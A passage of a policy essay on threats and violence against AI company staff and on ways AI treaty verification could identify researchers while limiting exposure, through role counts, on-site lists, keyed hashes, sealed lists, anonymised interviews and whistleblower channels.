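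The best evidence that people want to hurt AI company staff comes from the United States and concerns individuals acting without state backing. Prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old man travelled from Texas to San Francisco to kill the chief executive of an AI company, threw a Molotov cocktail at the executive's home on 10 April 2026 and then tried to set fire to a related business. He has pleaded not guilty. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) does not name the executive, but Fortune (2026) identifies him as Sam Altman of OpenAI. Fortune also reports gunfire at Altman's home two days later, though the authorities attributed only the first attack to hatred of AI.

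Five days after the firebombing, a man followed an employee through a door at Anthropic's offices and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed". He showed the guard an envelope with the executive's name on it and said he needed to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) found it in records they viewed for The Wall Street Journal and reported it in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*.

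Executives are better protected than their staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and others are spending millions of dollars on their leaders' security, according to Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026). The American Prospect reports that Anthropic also pays for a service that watches for trouble. On one trip, the service warned the company's security team about an hour ahead that a protest had moved forward, and the team took an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. Few researchers could expect such protection, even after a published list made them prominent.

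Lone attackers can target only people they have heard of, which may be why the document found after the April attack concerned chief executives and investors. A published list of key researchers would give them the names of less senior employees, with official confirmation that those people matter. Attackers with the fewest resources would therefore gain the most from the list, even if a foreign intelligence service learned very little from it.

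People who hate a whole company can threaten its employees or wait outside its offices without knowing anyone's name, and a shorter staff list would not stop them. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat, Wired reported, and advised them to remove their badges when they left the building. Ellis and colleagues describe a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name and allegedly threatened to skin the children of its employees.

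### Ali Ehsanian

Iranian state media blame Israel for the death of the AI researcher Ali Ehsanian in Nice in the spring of 2026, but Press TV's *Mystery surrounds death of Iranian AI pioneer in France* (2026) gives no account of how he died. The date is also uncertain. Most reports put his death on 28 March, but Ben Ari notes that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, placed it in April. Press TV says he was buried nearly six weeks after he died, but other Iranian outlets reported the burial on 11 June, almost eleven weeks after 28 March. A death at the end of April would fit both Press TV's interval and Baghaei's date, though it is just as likely that Press TV made a mistake.

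The French record is no clearer. *Iranian AI pioneer killed, Tehran blames Mossad* (Bar, 2026) first reports that French police called the case unsolved and did not rule out murder, then that they issued no public statement naming Ehsanian or confirming a murder investigation. Baghaei linked the death to the murders of two other Iranians in France and spoke of racism as well as terrorism, so his account did not closely follow Press TV's theory.

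Ehsanian's work does not make him an obvious target. His doctoral thesis was about using machine learning to manage future mobile phone networks, according to *EHSANIAN Ali*, a profile from EURECOM, the French engineering school where he studied. Such networks have military uses, and Press TV says he worked with Iran's defence ministry during his military service from 2018 to 2020. But his staff page listed four conference papers and a poster, which is normal for a doctoral student but not much for a national pioneer.

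If someone did kill him because of his research, they would not have needed an inspector's file to identify him or find his workplace. The same EURECOM page gave his field, email address, telephone number and office, which shows how much a university may publish about a junior researcher.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons work

Weapons science and AI research have similar numbers of people at the top. Israel began by reviewing the files of 400 Iranian scientists and chose about a dozen to kill. DeepSeek has credited 356 people across seven papers, and 31 of them worked on all seven. In both cases a small group seems to have provided most of the continuity, and a list of its members would be the most dangerous one to leak.

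AI researchers are probably easier to replace than weapons scientists, so attacking them would be less likely to stop the technology. Iran had one weapons programme, and its designers could not publish what they learned. Several companies in more than one country build advanced AI models, their staff move between them, and DeepSeek describes many of its methods in papers. An attacker who killed one team would leave its rivals untouched. New recruits are also plentiful, and China can train them without sending them abroad. Of the 271 DeepSeek authors with known affiliations, 145 have spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

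However, a supply of graduates does not guarantee a supply of people who can run the largest training projects. DeepSeek has kept crediting the same small group while adding many others, which suggests that experience is important. Losing that group might delay DeepSeek by months. The delay would matter to a government that believed it was in a close race, even if it made little difference to the field as a whole.

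AI researchers differ from weapons scientists most in what the public already knows about their work. Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi's neighbours knew his name and that he was a physicist, but not that he had worked on a bomb. An AI researcher's neighbours can often find out which model the researcher helped to build. Declaring the names and specialities of most staff at commercial laboratories would therefore add much less than declaring Tehranchi's would have before anyone exposed his role.

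That comparison does not hold for people on secret military AI projects, or for those at commercial companies whose work never appears in a paper. They are much more like Iran's scientists, since an adversary might know them only as university lecturers or software engineers. Inspectors would also have the most reason to ask about them, because nobody can check a hidden project by reading its publications.

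The two fields also differ in their history of violence against researchers. Physics World describes Iranian physicists and engineers as having been singled out for almost two decades, but no public evidence shows that a state has killed anyone for AI research. A government that wants an AI company's knowledge can usually try to hire its staff or steal its files. The sixth premise of Iran's argument, that naming AI researchers would expose them in the way nuclear scientists were allegedly exposed, is therefore weak for people who already publish under their own names. It is much stronger for the unnamed staff of a secret project, especially if their government's rivals come to see advanced AI as they once saw an Iranian bomb.

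## What AI verification needs from people, and how to get it with fewer names

Plans for checking an international agreement on AI usually start with computer chips, which are expensive, hard to make and produced in a handful of factories. Under these plans, inspectors turn to people for what they can't learn from the chips. The number of names an AI transparency arrangement needs therefore depends on what it restricts and how much inspectors can learn by other means.

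### What the proposals ask of people

The most demanding plan is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban the largest training runs and any research that moves AI towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on banned topics or now work on similar ones. The treaty's technical body could also track those researchers' employment, and auditors from the two countries could work inside high-risk organisations.

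Scher (2026), one of the drafters, later looked more closely at the research ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to support the ban, including monitoring software on researchers' work devices and signed statements from five or more employees in different divisions that no banned research is under way. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these measures for political repression.

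*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only agreements about very large projects, which use thousands of chips for months. It describes six layers of checks, each meant to work if the others fail. Three use hardware, and the others are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) trust people much less as a source of evidence in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative.

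| Proposal | Interviews | Whistleblowing | Resident auditors | Tracking of specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | By American and Chinese officials; home state may oversee | Anonymous channels; asylum for whistleblowers and families | From the US and China | Employment status |
| Scher | Home state may oversee | Anonymous channels, rewards, asylum | Full-time | Monitoring software, intelligence gathering |
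| Baker and colleagues | Limited to agreed questions | Regular visits to a building the inspectors control | Not among the six layers | National intelligence only |
| Harack and colleagues | Useful when little is at stake | Useful mainly in open settings | Inspectors visit data centres | Probably infeasible |

Researchers disagree mainly about how hard a state would try to cheat. Harack and colleagues expect a determined state to keep witnesses away from inspectors and give secret work only to loyal people. Baker and colleagues accept that the reliability of checks that rely on people is unclear, but point out that governments could start using them quickly. They add that cheating the hardware checks also takes accomplices, such as engineers who tamper with the chips, and any of them might talk.

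The draft treaty protects names poorly. One article requires the technical body to keep sensitive information about individuals as confidential as possible in its reports, but the next requires it to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A separate clause allows disclosure of a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but the draft does not specify which rule takes precedence if a Chinese engineer reports a Chinese laboratory. The draft also permits military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort, and cites Israel's June 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities as a precedent. It does not list researchers as targets, but a government asked to identify its specialists would probably remember that the same Israeli campaign killed scientists in their homes.

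### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have agreed to far less than this. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) provide for neither inspections nor lists of researchers. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the leaders' summit that week ended without a formal AI agreement. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that in November the governments were still developing the channel and planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. They could do both without naming anyone except the officials who run the channel.

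Chinese negotiators might be suspicious of a later request for names. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials value AI safety talks partly because the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. The negotiators could reasonably conclude that a staff list would serve the same purpose.

### What names add to chip counts and site visits

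Inspectors can establish how much computing power a company has by counting chips and visiting data centres. Monitoring devices might also show them what the chips were doing. But some important research needs little hardware. Scher cites a finding by Peter Barnett that around half of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 took less computing power than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, provide. The draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 of these chips outside monitored facilities. A small team could therefore do banned research on hardware it was allowed to own, and inspectors would probably have to learn about it from people.

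Names would let inspectors follow specialists from one employer to another, as the IAEA followed Fakhrizadeh. Suppose twelve engineers who built a company's training system leave within a month and none of them turns up anywhere else. Inspectors would have a reason to look for a secret project even if they could account for every known chip. A headcount might not reveal the departures, because the company could have hired twelve replacements. With names, inspectors could also notice that two laboratories had declared the same person, or separately question two people who ran the same experiment.

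It is uncertain how long the list would have to be. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up 2,708 contributors credited on six companies' models, then allowed for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which publish too little for their staff to be counted this way. They think only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. A ban on research could lead inspectors to list people from these larger groups, whereas a limit on huge training runs concerns far fewer people.

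Famous researchers may also be the wrong people to list. Baker and colleagues identify who would know about each kind of violation. For a hidden data centre, the witnesses include builders, maintenance workers, chip suppliers and finance staff, few of whom would appear on a list of leading AI scientists.

### Counts by role

A company can declare how many people do each job without naming them, much as states do for biodefence laboratories. Inspectors can compare the numbers with the desks, entry passes and total payroll, and ask whether the staffing is normal for such a project. A count doesn't identify anyone if the group is large, though it does reveal the company's priorities.

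People in small groups are harder to protect, even when records omit their names. Suppose a laboratory with 60 staff declares that 44 people work on training, 15 on testing and one on protecting the model's weights from theft. If only one employee has ever spoken at a security conference, an adversary can work out who does that job. The adversary also learns from the count that nobody else does it, so that person would be hard to replace.

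Changing "one" to "fewer than five" would not help if the laboratory also gave the total, because 60 − 44 − 15 = 1. The laboratory would have to merge the two smaller groups and declare 16 people working on testing and security. Repeated counts can also identify people. If a team grows from six to seven in the month that a well-known researcher joins the company, readers can guess that the researcher joined that team.

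Counts are also easy to falsify. A company hiding a team of 30 could leave it out and count 30 other people twice, at two different sites, so the total still matched the payroll. Inspectors would struggle to detect this without a way to tell employees apart.

### Lists that stay in the building

Inspectors could read a full staff list at the company's office and leave without a copy. Iran's safeguards agreement already allows this for sensitive design information. They could check the names there against contracts and entry logs, then choose people to interview. The inspectorate would have no list for anyone to steal. But the inspectors would still remember some names, as David Kay did in Iraq, and would probably remember the important ones best.

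The list should contain no more than the inspectors need. Harack and colleagues warn that even the location of the home or workplace of someone in an important role may be sensitive. Inspectors have little use for home addresses, which would greatly help anyone trying to kill the people listed.

The company might alter the list between visits, but a hash function can expose this. It turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and changing one letter in the file produces a different string. Inspectors could take the string away, which cryptographers call a commitment, and recalculate it from the company's file on their next visit. A match would prove that the list had not changed since the last visit, but not that it was accurate in the first place. The file should include a long random number, so that nobody can guess its contents and test the guess against the string.

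Employees could help check a company's staff list. Baker and colleagues describe a room in which an employee reads the company's declarations about the employee's own work on a computer. Representatives of the company and of the inspectors are present but cannot see the screen. The same arrangement could let employees check their own entries on the staff list and report any colleagues missing from it.

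Keeping the list on site has two drawbacks. Inspectors cannot easily compare lists held by different companies, so they may not notice when two companies declare the same researcher. They also depend on the host to let them back in to see the list, so if a government shut them out, as Iran has done at its enrichment sites, they would have no record of whom to look for.

### Hashing 5,000 names

Hashing each name separately seems to solve the comparison problem. Companies would send the inspectorate only the resulting codes. The same name would give the same code at every company, so the inspectorate could spot duplicates, and nobody can reverse a good hash function to recover a name.

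An adversary can match codes to people by hashing a list of likely names, without reversing the hash function. Suppose spies steal the codes for a company's 500 staff and already have the names of 5,000 AI researchers. An ordinary laptop can hash all 5,000 names and check for matches in a fraction of a second. If 300 of the company's staff are on the list, the spies now know that those 300 work there. The other 200 stay hidden only until the spies try a longer list that includes them. Even with a deliberately slow hash function that took a full second for each name, the spies would finish in under an hour and a half. Hashing the names of all 70,000 people who attend the top conferences would take less than a day.

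A secret key prevents this. The key is a long random number that a computer combines with each name before hashing:

**Plain code = hash(name)**

**Keyed identifier = hash(secret key and name)**

The spies still have their 5,000 names, but they cannot calculate the matching codes without the key. A key of 256 random bits has far too many possible values to try.

Every choice of who holds the key has a drawback. If each company holds its own, the codes from different companies will not match, and a dishonest company can give one employee two codes. If the inspectorate holds a single key for everyone, it can find duplicates, but the inspectorate, or anyone who steals the key along with the codes, can also test all 5,000 names.

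A safer option would be to lock the key inside a tamper-resistant device that the inspectorate and the inspected state can operate only together. The device would need a daily limit on names, because anyone who could submit them freely could test all 5,000. At ten names a day, testing them all would take 500 days. Registering the company's 500 real employees would take 50 days at the same rate, so the operators would have to relax the limit at first and record every request.

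Keyed identifiers also depend on what people type in. A Chinese or Persian name often has several spellings in Latin letters, and each spelling gives a different code, so one person could appear twice. Two people with the same name would share a code unless the company added a birth date or identity number. Inspectors would have to check these details against documents, so they would still see some of the names.

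If a person's code never changes, a reader can identify them without the key. Suppose the holder of code 4471 worked on one model, moved to another team in March and changed employers in June. A reader could match those dates with a public career profile. Changing the key every year would stop readers from linking records across years, but it would also stop inspectors from following specialists over time, which is one of the best reasons to collect names.

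### Sealed lists

A company could encrypt its staff list and deposit it with the inspectorate or a neutral custodian. The agreement would specify when an entry could be opened, for example after inspectors found undeclared chips or received a credible whistleblower report. If the inspected state and the custodian each held half of the key, neither could read the list alone.

Sealing fixes the company's account at a particular date, so the company cannot change it later. If inspectors then find an engineer at a secret site, they can open her entry to see whether the company declared her and what job it listed.

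Inspectors could also open a few entries at random and check them. Harack and colleagues describe this method for private data in general. If 25 of the 500 entries were false, opening ten would give inspectors about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Opening 50 would raise the chance to about 93 percent, but inspectors would learn 50 more names. Neither check would find people the company had left off, since they have no entries to open.

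The state could block the list from being opened by withholding its half of the key, and would be most tempted to do so when the list mattered most. The agreed grounds for opening it might also arise during a crisis, so names would be revealed when relations between the two governments were at their worst. Opening even a single entry shows whom the inspectors suspect, which helps an adversary choose a target.

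### Interviews that leave names out of the report

Inspectors could ask to interview someone who worked on a particular training run, rather than a named person, and choose at random from the eligible staff. Their report could give the conclusion without the interviewee's name. It would also need to avoid descriptions such as "the engineer who restarted the failed run", which colleagues and rivals might recognise. These steps would protect interviewees from foreign governments that read the report, but would do little to protect them from their employer or their own government, which would usually know who was interviewed.

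Inspectors who mainly want to question three people could request interviews with twenty, so that an adversary who stole the request letter would have more trouble telling which three mattered. This would require 17 extra interviews and draw some added attention to the people added to the list.

Random selection can also miss the people who know about a hidden project. If ten of a company's 500 staff know about one, twenty random interviews have only about a one in three chance of including any of them. Even then, the interviews would reveal the project only if someone admitted it or gave themselves away.

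A company could also send a coached stand-in. Baker and colleagues suggest checking interviewees' publications and social media, and testing whether they have the knowledge their job requires. Inspectors who check publications will learn the person's name, though they may be able to keep it out of their files. They can ask technical questions without knowing the name. Someone who ran a training job can probably explain why it crashed and what they changed, while a stand-in with a memorised script may struggle.

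Both proposals Scher worked on would let the researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. An observer might stop a foreign official from threatening or trying to recruit the researcher. But this would bring back the problem inspectors had in Iraq, where they could not believe scientists who spoke in front of an Iraqi official, even when the scientists were telling the truth.

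### Protected whistleblower channels

In Baker and colleagues' scheme, a company regularly sends relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Every visit lasts the same time, so the company cannot tell from its length who talked. Harack and colleagues consider a version that reveals even less, in which each visitor gives a single bit of information, such as whether they know of a violation, and the system combines many answers before anyone sees the result.

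Such a channel could uncover a secret training run or a false declaration that inspectors had missed, without a staff list leaving the company. However, pooling the answers does not always hide who spoke. If 100 employees attend but only two knew about the project, a single "yes" leaves the company with two suspects. Sending another hundred who knew nothing would not help. One bit also gives inspectors no idea where to look, and a more detailed report would be easier to trace to its author.

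Harack and colleagues conclude that whistleblower programmes can work in relatively open settings such as academic research, but not for militaries or secret government projects. A state could keep the people who know about a violation out of the programme, or threaten their families. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. These views are compatible because Scher is comparing whistleblowers with other ways of finding such projects, most of which are weak, while Harack and colleagues are asking whether a government could rely on whistleblowers when its security was at stake.

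Rewards might persuade more people to speak. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. Money and asylum also give people a reason to invent violations, as the proposed American visas might have done in Iraq. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when inspectors can confirm the claim independently. That would discourage liars but leave an honest whistleblower unpaid if the company destroyed the evidence.

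### The price of anonymity

Omissions are the hardest problem for inspectors, whether or not they have names. As Harack and colleagues point out, a state can give a convincing account of what a known team does, but can hardly prove that no other team exists. Inspectors with a full list of names can at least compare it with published papers, conference programmes and the memories of former colleagues, and ask why a prominent researcher is missing. If they have only codes or counts, someone who knows the names must make that comparison for them.

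Anonymity also makes it harder to hold people responsible. The signed statements in Scher's catalogue are modelled on an American law that makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties if they lie. An anonymous signature would provide much less assurance. If only well-known executives signed, the statements would expose almost nobody new, but executives may not know what a small team is doing. Signatures from several divisions, as Scher proposes, might supply that knowledge, but they would also create a short list of well-informed employees.

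A state can also use its researchers' safety as a pretext for hiding them. Iran stopped answering the IAEA's questions about weapons work well before the undisputed killings began, yet its later fears were clearly justified. Inspectors facing a similar refusal could offer protections that match the stated fear. A government worried about leaks from the inspectorate should be willing to show inspectors a list of names that never leaves its own building. If it refuses, it may be hiding a project, or it may think the inspectors are spies. The American briefings of Kay's teams would not ease that suspicion.

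Inspectors could limit exposure by starting with chips and staff counts by role, and asking for names only when a particular discrepancy remains. In the earlier invented example, a list of 500 staff would give an adversary an average of 20 new identifications, after accounting for the chance of a leak. If inspectors took away only 20 names, chosen at random, the average would fall to 0.8. The benefit would be smaller if they chose the 20 most important people, because a leak would then reveal which staff mattered most.

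Automation may leave fewer people to interview. Baker and colleagues expect that interviews and whistleblowing could become less effective as AI does more of the work of building AI. The remaining staff might include managers, data centre staff and those who oversee the systems. Inspectors could examine the AI systems' records instead, and Scher notes that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely. But the remaining staff would be easier to single out, and more of the counts by role would show only one person.
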